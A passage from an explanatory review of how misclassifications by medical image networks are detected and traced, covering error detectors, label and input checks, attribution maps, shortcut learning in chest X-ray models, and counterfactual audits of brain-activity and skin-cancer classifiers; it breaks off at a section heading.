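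Once the detector flags a case, the user can explore it in three ways. Johnsen and colleagues demonstrated each on a different task.

| Task | Detector's MCC | Exploration of one flagged error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.48 | Find similar past errors |
| Heart disease from patient records | 0.45 | Check whether the case is an outlier, and in which feature |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.38 | Reword the input and see whether the answer changes |

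For the digits, the detector compared the activity in a hidden layer with the activity recorded for past right and wrong answers. It flagged about 26 of 1,000 test images. The network misclassified roughly 30 of the 1,000, so the detector's MCC of 0.48 implies that about half of its flags were right and that it missed about half of the errors. For one flagged image, a 9 classified as a 5, the exploration retrieved the five most similar training images that the network had also wrongly classified as 5, so that a user could see what they had in common and begin to identify an error group.

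The heart-disease classifier was a set of decision trees, not a neural network. The flagged patient's extreme age is a plausible reason for the error, but confirming this would require showing that the classifier does worse on other patients of that age.

In the third demonstration, the network's prediction for a misclassified review changed from positive to negative in seven of ten paraphrases. But the paraphrase that Johnsen and colleagues print also omits part of the review and makes the criticism more direct, so the network may have responded to the clearer text rather than to the new wording alone. They describe these explorations as a way to generate hypotheses, which fits the examples, since each suggests a cause without establishing it.

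### Predicting failures from internal features

In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (September 2026), Ma, Peng and colleagues tried to obtain the warning and the reason from the same source. They worked on segmentation, a task related to classification, in which a network marks the parts of a scan that belong to a tumour. A segmentation network fails when its outline overlaps too little with a specialist's, whereas a classifier fails when it assigns the wrong class to a whole case.

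Researchers adapted MedSAM, a general network for outlining structures in medical images, to prostate MRI. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers. This small network rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of 1,536. Some features matched concepts such as the tumour or a zone of the prostate, and two radiologists agreed with the labels they were shown. Other useful features matched nothing a doctor would name. When an outline failed, fewer features were active, and their activity was weaker. The researchers then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict failure from the features at all six layers.

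The detector achieved an F1 score of 0.635 on the original dataset (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures caught). Comparing the outlines of six altered copies of each image achieved 0.592. The gap was larger on a second prostate dataset, which the researchers had not used for training. The detector had an AUC of 0.736 there, while four scores based on the network's output stayed between 0.48 and 0.53, close to chance. However, the detector's false positive rate at 95% sensitivity was 64.4%, far too high for routine use.

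The comparison with output scores is also uneven, because the new detector was trained on labelled failures and the output scores were not. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which covers a deployed model at 73 sites in eight countries, also found that trained detectors did best. Part of the new detector's advantage may therefore come from its training rather than from the internal features.

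Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which features tend to accompany a failure, not what causes it. When they doubled the strength of one tumour feature, the outlines became much worse, while doubling a random feature did no harm. The tumour feature therefore influences the outline, but this does not prove that its weak activity causes the failures.

### Is it really the model's mistake?

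Whether the alert comes from a detector or from a doctor who disagrees, four other faults can look like a mistake by the network.

| Possible fault | What to inspect | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or disputed label | New readings by several experts who have seen neither the label nor the model's answer, or a stronger test such as a biopsy | The new evidence supports the model's answer, or the experts cannot agree |
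| Bad input | The original file, its quality and every processing step before the network | Repairing only the input corrects the answer |
| Badly set threshold | The scores of this case and of many labelled local cases | A new threshold keeps both kinds of error within the limit on fresh local cases |
| Class the model never learned | The classes and subtypes in the training data | Experts identify the case as something that is not among them |

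Even a small share of wrong labels can account for many apparent errors. Suppose that a network sorts 10,000 films into two classes and is wrong on 4% of them, and that, independently, 2% of the labels are wrong. The network then disagrees with the label on 392 of the 400 films it gets wrong and on 192 films it gets right, so about a third of the apparent errors are label errors. If the network were wrong on only 1% of films, the proportion would be about two thirds. An investigator should therefore suspect the labels more when the network is more accurate.

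Chest X-rays provide indirect evidence that wrong labels are a real problem. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the labels at the American hospital came from text mining of radiologists' reports, and the researchers think that some of the apparent false positives were real findings that the labels had missed. The networks' average AUC was higher in Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on each label, than at the hospital where the networks had trained (0.893 against 0.829 for one network). Cleaner labels would explain this, but the patients and camera positions also differed, so the comparison can't give a label error rate. Among skin lesions, Bungert and colleagues found that one of the most confident errors lay deep among the benign cases, which meant either that its subtype was rare in the training data or that its label was wrong.

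In security, labels often come from antivirus products that disagree with one another, and an analyst may have to run the file on an isolated machine to decide which label is right. In any field, experts should also recheck a random sample of cases where the model and the label agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can lower the model's error count but never raise it.

Some errors come from bad inputs. For example, some X-ray files store brightness in reverse, and a program that fails to invert them gives the network a negative. Subtler changes can also matter. Bungert and colleagues found that brightening images of malignant skin lesions and lung nodules made them look like benign ones. The software can also change an answer. When Chapagai and colleagues ran one trained network under a different version of a software library, only 553 of 305,676 decisions (0.18%) changed, but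 one probability moved by 0.19. An investigator should therefore rerun the exact file on the exact software that was in use. If a specialist can easily read a poor image and the network can't, the error is partly due to the network.

At Stanford, one network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for that finding was still 0.83. The network ranked patients reasonably well, but the threshold from the first hospital was far too high for the new one. Some threshold will correct almost any individual error, so confirming this fault requires testing a new threshold on many cases. Detectors also have thresholds. The liver study points out that setting them requires examples of local failures, which are rare when a model is good and may have to be collected again after the model is updated.

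**Unknown classes.** Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network has learned, so an input from any other class is still assigned to one of them, and the network's confidence may not reveal the error. Fazla et al. (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, hid the correct option from 12 models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. Accuracy collapsed, but the models' measured uncertainty barely changed. Those models work with text as well as images, but Bungert and colleagues saw something similar in a classifier of skin lesions. As they gradually filtered out the least confident answers, the error rate averaged about 0.5% on familiar types of lesion and 49% on types missing from the training data. Malware changes so quickly that security teams run separate checks for this kind of drift.

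Sorting errors in this way shows how to fix them. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) points out that retraining may fix a classifier's ordinary errors, while unfamiliar or manipulated inputs need better filtering.

### The patient with the hip operation

The invented patient from the first section shows how the checks work together. The network classified the film as pneumonia with 0.97 confidence, and a ward doctor questioned the result because the patient had no fever or cough.

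Two radiologists who had seen neither the original report nor the network's prediction found clear lungs, and a CT scan the same day showed the same, so the label was right. The input was also sound. When an engineer decoded the original file again, the brightness was correct and the software used in training gave a confidence of 0.96, and the radiologists had read the film without difficulty. The threshold was not the problem, because although a threshold of 0.98 would have prevented the alarm, it would also have missed 70 of the 100 patients with pneumonia in the hospital's 1,000 test films. The network had learned the "no pneumonia" class from training data that contained thousands of films of clear lungs, though few of them were bedside films, which is worth following up.

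The verdict is a genuine misclassification, a false positive whose cause is still unknown. It came to light only because a doctor was suspicious.

Probably none of the detectors in this section would have flagged this error. The confidence was 0.97, and conformal prediction would have returned "pneumonia" as the only answer. Rotating the film slightly would have left the corner mark in place. If the mark dominates the network's representation of the film, that representation is also close to those of the pneumonia training films, most of which have the same mark. Shin and Kim concede that CANARY cannot catch errors like this, in which the network represents the input as typical of the wrong class. Segmentation errors can be even harder to detect. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), when the network missed a structure entirely, there was no marked region to score, and the researchers had to count such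 cases separately as undetectable failures.

Finding these errors requires evidence from outside the network, such as a CT scan, a patient's recovery or a second sensor. A hospital can collect this evidence systematically by choosing accepted answers at random and checking each one thoroughly. If 300 such checks find no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 accepted answers are wrong.

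## Finding which parts of the input drove the wrong answer

The film of the patient with the hip operation shows clear lungs, a heart, ribs, shoulders and a small mark in one corner, and any of these could have led the network to report pneumonia. An attribution map can narrow down the possibilities by scoring parts of the input. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM base the scores on how the output responds to small changes, while occlusion, LIME and Shapley values base them on the effect of removing parts of the input. All six methods can explain any number that the network computes, so the investigator first has to choose which number to explain.

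### Explaining a difference between two scores

Attribution software usually explains the score of the class that the network chose. For a misclassification, this can point to the wrong part of the image. Suppose that a network classifies a harmless mole as melanoma in a photo that also shows a ruler. The mole's dark pigment adds 5 to the melanoma score and 5 to the harmless score, while the ruler adds 2 to the melanoma score and takes 1 from the harmless score. A map of the melanoma score would highlight the pigment, although the pigment favours neither class. To find out why the network chose melanoma rather than the true class, the investigator should explain the difference:

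d(x) = z_wrong(x) − z_true(x)

The pigment contributes 0 to this difference and the ruler contributes 3. With softmax, d is also the log odds of the wrong class against the true one, ln(p_wrong / p_true), so the network gives the wrong class a higher probability exactly when d is positive.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice matters. For a photo of an elephant, a network's three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant, and the maps of their class scores looked alike. The maps of their probabilities differed, and the ears were the crucial difference. But a probability, unlike the difference d, depends on every class, so a region can lower it by raising the score of a third class unrelated to the error.

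Many X-ray networks have one output per disease and convert each output into a probability separately. The score for a disease is therefore the log odds of disease against no disease, and a map of that score explains the right contrast. In every other case the investigator needs to know the true class, which is another reason to check the reference label first.

### Methods that follow gradients

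**Plain gradients.** The gradient at a pixel measures how fast d changes as the pixel becomes slightly brighter:

gᵢ = ∂d/∂xᵢ

This can miss an important feature when the network's response has levelled off. Suppose the corner mark adds 4 × min(b, 1) to d, where b is the mark's brightness, and that b is 2 on this film. The mark contributes 4, but making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change d, so its gradient is zero.

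**Integrated gradients.** This method avoids the problem by starting from a baseline image x′, such as an all-black one. It follows a straight path from the baseline to the real image and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂d(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black baseline, the mark's brightness rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 4 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 2. Multiplying this average by the change in brightness gives the correct contribution of 4. Over the whole image, the attributions add up to d(x) − d(x′).

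If the baseline were grey, with a brightness of 1, the mark would get an attribution of 0. Both attributions are correct because each explains the difference from a different baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the map. A pixel that equals its baseline always gets zero, so a black baseline hides the importance of black areas. A variant called expected gradients uses many real images as baselines and averages the results.

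**Grad-CAM.** Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. The result for each pattern is a feature map, a grid of H × W cells that records where the pattern appears. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one layer, usually the last:

1. For each feature map Aₖ, average the gradient of d over all cells to get a weight: αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂d/∂Aₖ(u,v).
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up: M(u,v) = Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v).
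3. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The resulting map is coarse. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on chest X-rays, the last grid had 10 × 10 cells for an image of 320 × 320 pixels, so each cell covered a block 32 pixels wide. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its patterns are simpler and less closely tied to the classes. Step 3 also discards all evidence against the explained class, so an investigator who wants to contrast two classes should subtract one class score from the other before step 1, not subtract the finished maps.

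In that network, the cell values from step 2 add up exactly to the class score minus its bias. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it cannot be used to check the score independently because it contains the same evidence.

### Methods that remove parts of the input

**Occlusion.** The investigator covers a patch P, runs the network again and records the change:

Δ_P = d(x) − d(x with P covered)

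Occlusion covers each part of the image in turn and maps how much the score changes. It can miss redundant features. If a chest X-ray has two marks and either is enough to raise the pneumonia score, covering one at a time doesn't change the score, so both appear unimportant.

The result also depends on what replaces the patch. Zintgraf and colleagues filled each patch with ten plausible alternatives in turn, based on the pixels around it, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They measured how far the log odds of the class had fallen. For example, if replacing the corner mark lowered the probability of pneumonia from 0.97 to 0.50, the odds would have halved five times. Patches 10 pixels wide worked best on their photos. Removing single pixels had a measurable effect that was hard to interpret, and very large patches blurred the map.

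A network can respond to a plain grey patch used to cover part of an image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network component that gives heavy weight to text in the corner of X-rays. When they covered the text with grey, the component gave the corner even more weight. When they instead filled the area with texture from the surrounding image, the weight fell in 158 of 200 X-rays.

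**LIME.** The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME divides the image into segments of similar pixels, creates many versions with random segments hidden, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs by minimising

Σ_s π(s) × (d(x_s) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible in version s and 0 if it is hidden, and π(s) gives more weight to versions close to the original. The fitted weight wⱼ is the attribution of segment j. Because the versions are random, two runs on the same film can give different maps.

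**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in d when the region becomes visible, taken over every order in which the regions could appear:

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [d(S ∪ {j}) − d(S)]

The sum covers every set S of regions that does not include j, and n is the number of regions. Suppose that a network takes a truck in a snowy field for a tank, and an analyst divides the photo into the object and the background. The difference between the tank score and the truck score is:

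| Visible regions | Tank score minus truck score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Object alone | 2 |
| Background alone | 3 |
| Both | 6 |

The object adds 2 if it appears first and 6 − 3 = 3 if it appears after the background, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The background adds 3 if it appears first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it appears second, so its value is 3.5. The two values add up to 6, the full difference. Occlusion would give the object 3 and the background 4, which add up to 7 rather than 6 because occlusion double-counts the part of the effect that arises only when both are present.

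The background has the larger share, but removing it would leave a difference of 2, so the network would still output "tank". Removing a region with a high attribution therefore may not correct the answer.

An exact calculation needs a run for every combination of regions. Two regions need four runs, but 20 need more than a million, so practical tools such as SHAP rely on approximations. The six methods compare as follows:

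| Method | Main assumption | Cost per image | Choices that can change the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Tiny changes reveal what matters | One run forwards and one backwards | Class score or probability |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline represents missing information | Tens or hundreds of runs in both directions | Baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Each cell describes the same place in the image | One run forwards and one backwards | Layer |
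| Occlusion | Parts act separately, and a covered image is still a normal input | One run per patch; 20 to 70 minutes for Zintgraf and colleagues, with ten fillings per patch | Patch size and filling |
| LIME | The effects of the segments roughly add up | 1,000 runs in the study by Chapagai and colleagues | Segments, filling, weighting and random versions |
| Shapley values | Every combination of regions is a meaningful input | 2ⁿ runs, or fewer with an approximation | Regions and filling |

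### COVID-19 detectors and the edges of the film

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned. The study, published in a journal in 2021, is still the best-known use of attribution to explain a failure in medical imaging.

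Their first dataset followed common practice, combining 408 positive films that other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital. Because the positive and negative films came from different sources, a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. The second dataset was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films from the same region of Spain.

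DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and measured an AUC above 0.99 on new films from the training sources. When they tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Simpler models lost just as much, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

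They then used expected gradients, with negative training films as baselines, to map which parts of individual films influenced the predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and arrows and notes that occurred only in the films from journals and websites. Other maps highlighted the edges of the film, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. On one positive film, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

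The researchers gathered further evidence by training two networks to generate images. One turned COVID-19-negative films into films that resembled positive ones, and the other did the reverse. Two more networks learned to tell generated films from real ones, which forced the generators to make realistic changes. The generators also had to restore the original when a film was converted to the other class and back. They changed the brightness of the lungs, as a real difference in disease would require, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the generated films to their new class.

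The generated images support the maps, because a method that used no information about the detectors found many of the same features. But each generated film differed from the original in several ways at once, so its new classification does not show which change was responsible.

The researchers therefore changed one feature at a time. When they moved the side marker of a positive film onto a negative film, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to even. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the odds more. The opposite swap lowered the positive film's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, still about 80 to 1 in favour of COVID-19. In this one pair of films, the marker had a large effect but was not the only influence. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film, where they tended to appear in positive films, raised its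 log odds by about 6.5.

Even an AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 at new hospitals may overstate how much the detectors had learned about the disease. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at those hospitals, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher, so a shortcut based on either could still work in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the performance, though they did not measure the share directly.

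### Pneumonia models and hospital identity

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the original study, which used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but on only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

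A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH achieved an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. On films from Indiana, it achieved 0.815. Ranking the combined films by hospital alone would have achieved 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films.

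The researchers mapped that second network on a grid of 49 cells. On average, about 36 of the cells were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. A plain map would have highlighted most of the film, so they subtracted the other two hospitals' scores from the NIH score, and then subtracted the average. This contrast between classes made a metal side marker in the corner stand out. Because the mapped network was trained to recognise hospitals, the map shows that the marker was available to the pneumonia network as a clue, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

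An experiment that didn't use maps provided better evidence. The researchers assembled training sets of the same size and overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai films and 0.1% of the NIH films showed pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana AUCs are imprecise because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance.

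### Chest X-ray research in 2025 and 2026

Both studies examined networks that are now years old. Newer research still finds signs of shortcuts, but it also gives reasons to doubt that attribution maps can detect them.

Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They examined MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both images and text, by attaching small classifiers to 17 points in its image network. The final classifier had AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812, a much smaller gap. For drains, confidence rose in the late layers, as earlier experiments with artificial local shortcuts would predict. Differences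 between scanners seemed to have an effect in earlier layers, but only four of the test X-rays from one scanner showed a collapsed lung. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers checked five X-rays labelled as having no drain and found drains in three.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi's study of corner text shows why the weight a network gives to a region may be a poor guide to what drives its answers. They worked with transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to combine information from them. One head in a transformer trained on ordinary photos gave more than twice as much weight to the top left corner as to the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. The researchers then disabled this head in a transformer trained to classify X-rays. The answer changed for 4.9% of those 123 X-rays and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads changed the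 answer for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that the corner text also influences the classifier through other heads. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the text hardly affects the classifier's answers.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can help detect errors. For each map, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the film that the chest occupied. A ratio of 1 means that attribution is no more concentrated in the chest than elsewhere. For the convolutional network, the typical ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, whether the network's positive finding was right or wrong. Greater concentration on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at the American training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. Adding the maps to a warning system calibrated at the first hospital therefore made it perform worse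 in Hanoi. Across both networks and all three sites, the results rule out an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011 from using the maps in addition to confidence.

Other researchers compare maps across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, an audit method that compares three networks. One is the network under test, one has the same task but balanced training data, and one predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each network, OSCAR ranks the regions of the image by their typical attribution. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's, and the balanced network's does not, the tested network may be using sex as a shortcut. In tests on photos, chest X-rays and brain scans, OSCAR's measures varied with how strongly the attribute was correlated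 with the answer in the training data. The method works even if people cannot see the shortcut, but someone has to suspect the attribute first and have labels for it, and the evidence is only correlational.

### What a map leaves out

An attribution map shows where the network found evidence, but not what the evidence was. If a map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to a shadow, a drain or the grain of a particular scanner's images. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, distinguish some of these possibilities by separately blurring the lungs to weaken texture, shuffling small tiles to disturb shape, and halving the brightness to weaken intensity. The alteration that lowers the class score most indicates which property matters most to the network. They used this during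 training to discourage reliance on a single property, and the F1 score of one network rose from 0.899 to 0.931. The test images came from the same pooled database, so the gain may not carry over to a new hospital. An investigator could still apply the three alterations to a single misclassified image.

Maps are especially poor at showing diffuse features, such as colour in a photo of a mole or contrast in an X-ray. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 detection. Suppose greater sharpness adds 0.1 to d in each of 49 cells, or 4.9 in total, while a corner mark adds 1 in a single cell. The map will have one bright spot, at the mark, although sharpness contributed almost five times as much. Changing the sharpness of the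 whole X-ray and watching the class scores would reveal the effect of sharpness far better.

A map can also look sensible when the answer is wrong. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system whose developers applied seven attribution methods to confirmed cases of each finding. The paper concludes from the maps that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy, not quirks of the dataset. But a confirmed case of a disease cannot be a false positive for it, and the false positives that Chapagai and colleagues studied had maps just as concentrated on the chest. They explain that a confident false alarm arises from strong apparent evidence for a disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true alarm.

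Some developers now train networks to produce better-looking maps. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, penalise a network until its maps resemble outlines of the lungs. This may reduce its reliance on the background, but it also makes a lung-centred map weaker evidence that the network used the lungs, because it was trained to produce such maps. Each cell in a late layer receives information from a wide area of the film, so a cell over the lungs can respond to a mark in the corner. If the map of the hip patient's film highlighted the corner, an engineer would have a specific feature to test, but the engineer would still have to test the mark even if the map highlighted the lungs.

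## Finding what change to the input would correct the answer

A counterfactual shows how an input would have to differ for the network to answer correctly, and an investigator can produce one for a single error. An attribution map may show that the corner of the hip patient's film influenced the network, but it does not show what change to the corner would correct the answer.

Matsui, Taki and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, did this for a network that takes a map of someone's brain activity and identifies the task they were doing in the scanner. The maps came from a public dataset of volunteers doing seven tasks, including gambling, moving parts of the body and processing emotions. The network classified 478 of 518 new maps correctly. One of its 40 errors was to assign a map from the emotion task to the social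 task. The researchers trained another network to alter this map until the classifier answered "emotion", and then subtracted the original map from the altered one. The difference showed that the classifier would have needed more activity in the occipital areas at the back of the brain, which process basic visual information, to answer correctly.

Activity in the visual areas probably reflects what the volunteers saw during the emotion task rather than their emotional response. The classifier had apparently learned a side effect of the task's design, and it failed on a volunteer whose visual areas were less active. This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on general knowledge of brain anatomy. Testing it would require recordings of an emotion task with different pictures, or with none.

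### The smallest realistic change

The search for a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, f the model, y the class that the model should have assigned, and D a measure of how much two inputs differ. The counterfactual is the input x′ that solves

minimise D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y and x′ is realistic

Without the last condition, the solution is often useless. Suppose that the hip patient's film has 320 × 320 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and that the gradient of the log odds of pneumonia is 0.01 or −0.01 at every pixel. A confidence of 0.97 corresponds to log odds of about 3.5. If the network is roughly linear near this film and D is the ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change that brings the log odds down to zero is

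δᵢ = −d × gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ²

where d is 3.5 and gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. The sum is 102,400 × 0.0001 = 10.24, so every pixel changes by about 0.0034, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 shades of grey. That is enough to bring the network to the point of changing its answer, but nobody could see the difference between the two films, let alone learn anything from it. Attackers use changes of this kind to fool classifiers.

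A realistic image is one that a real scanner could have produced. Nobody can write this down as a rule, so investigators usually train a generative model, a network that produces images, to learn it from examples. The COVID-19 study altered X-rays with one kind, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator with a discriminator that learns to tell its images from real ones. To produce counterfactuals, investigators also include the classifier in the generator's training, which minimises

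L = L_real + λ₁L_class + λ₂L_close

L_real is low when the discriminator classifies the altered image as real, and L_class is low when the classifier assigns it the target class. L_close is low when the generator can turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The investigator chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Training updates the generator and the discriminator but leaves the classifier unchanged.

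In the brain study, the altered maps corrected all 40 errors, partly because training rewarded the generator for changing the classifier's answer. For comparison, the researchers added the average difference between the right class and the wrong one to each misclassified map, which corrected only two errors. When they kept only the top 20% of the generator's changes, 24 of the 40 maps still received the right class.

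The discriminator still let some meaningless changes through. When Matsui and colleagues applied the generator to the same map eight times, a fine texture emerged that did not look like real brain activity. Adding such textures to other maps caused the classifier to assign an average of 55% of them to the generator's target class, compared with about 14% by chance. The textures are evidence of a weakness in the classifier, but a neuroscientist could not interpret them as an explanation.

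### Five skin-cancer classifiers

A counterfactual explains only one answer, so describing how a classifier behaves in general takes many counterfactuals. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used nearly a thousand pairs of counterfactuals to find out what five skin-cancer classifiers respond to (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). All five were poor at telling melanomas from similar-looking harmless growths on 282 images that none of them could have trained on.

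The audit covered dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and clinical images from ordinary cameras. The researchers trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image type. There were ten generators, and each took between a week and a month to train. From one photo, the generator made a version that the classifier labelled benign and a version that it labelled malignant. The researchers compared these versions with each other instead of with the original photo, so that any change the generator makes to every image would appear in both and cancel out.

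The auditors also changed the discriminator. In an earlier form of the technique, it compared generated images with real images that had received the same answer from the classifier. The generator could do well by copying whatever those images had in common, including features the classifier didn't use. In the audit, the discriminator compared generated images with real images of every kind, so copying those unused features no longer helped. The auditors set the weight on closeness by judgement, lowering it from the 100 suggested by the technique's inventors to 3 so that people could see the changes.

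The researchers discarded images that did not get the intended answer or had visible flaws, then kept pairs from 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photos for each classifier, 960 pairs in all. Two dermatologists independently examined every pair without knowing which classifier it came from or which image was the malignant version. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then recorded how the two differed, at first in their own words and later using a list compiled from those answers. This took each dermatologist about 24 hours, at half an hour for 20 pairs.

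The classifiers used many of the same features that dermatologists use. Darker pigment in the growth was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always pointed towards melanoma. Having more colours usually did too. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin and the lighting, often in opposite directions.

| Classifier | Origin | A notable finding |
|---|---|---|
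| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a research classifier famous for matching dermatologists | Pinker images looked more benign to it |
| ModelDerm | Research classifier from 2018, with a later version approved in Europe | On dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on, darker pigment pointed towards benign |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Pinker images and smoother background skin pointed towards melanoma |
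| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | It responded to irregular pigment networks, as dermatologists do |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Darker background skin pointed towards melanoma, more often than for the other four |

The researchers also tested one finding directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. When the images were pinker, DeepDerm gave more benign answers and Scanoma gave more malignant ones, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested. The largest change in any classifier's output was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, so a camera setting could be enough to change a borderline diagnosis. No comparable formula can add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so the evidence for most of the other findings comes only from the counterfactuals.

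The audit also explained three individual errors. Scanoma classified a harmless growth as malignant because of its dark pigment and irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual version that it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. Dermatologists would not normally take lighter pigment as a sign of melanoma, so the classifier used a relevant feature in the wrong direction. In another false alarm, Scanoma was influenced by the lack of prominent grooves in the background skin, which should not have mattered.

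These counts show how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, not how strongly it affected a classifier. A change too subtle for them to see could have a large effect. SIIM-ISIC had trained only on light skin, but the generators could not separate darker skin from dimmer lighting, so the audit does not establish that SIIM-ISIC responds to skin tone itself. To explain why a classifier might use features such as hair, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, one of the auditors, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit some of the results for clinical images, but on dermoscopic images hair usually pointed towards benign.

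### Surgical skin markings

The most convincing counterfactual is a real photograph of the same patient with one thing changed. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink and then with it. They ran both sets through a network approved as a medical device in Europe, and then cropped the photos to remove the ink.

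| Photos | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles classified as melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Differences between patients cannot explain this, since each mole was compared with and without ink, and no generator was involved. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles. Much of the increase in errors came from scores that rose past a fixed threshold.

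The network did better on cropped pictures than on pictures taken without ink. Other things around the mole may also have caused errors, or the network may work better when the mole fills more of the picture. Cropping changes both, so the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink more often than harmless moles did, but the experiment did not test this.

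### Adding disease to normal X-rays

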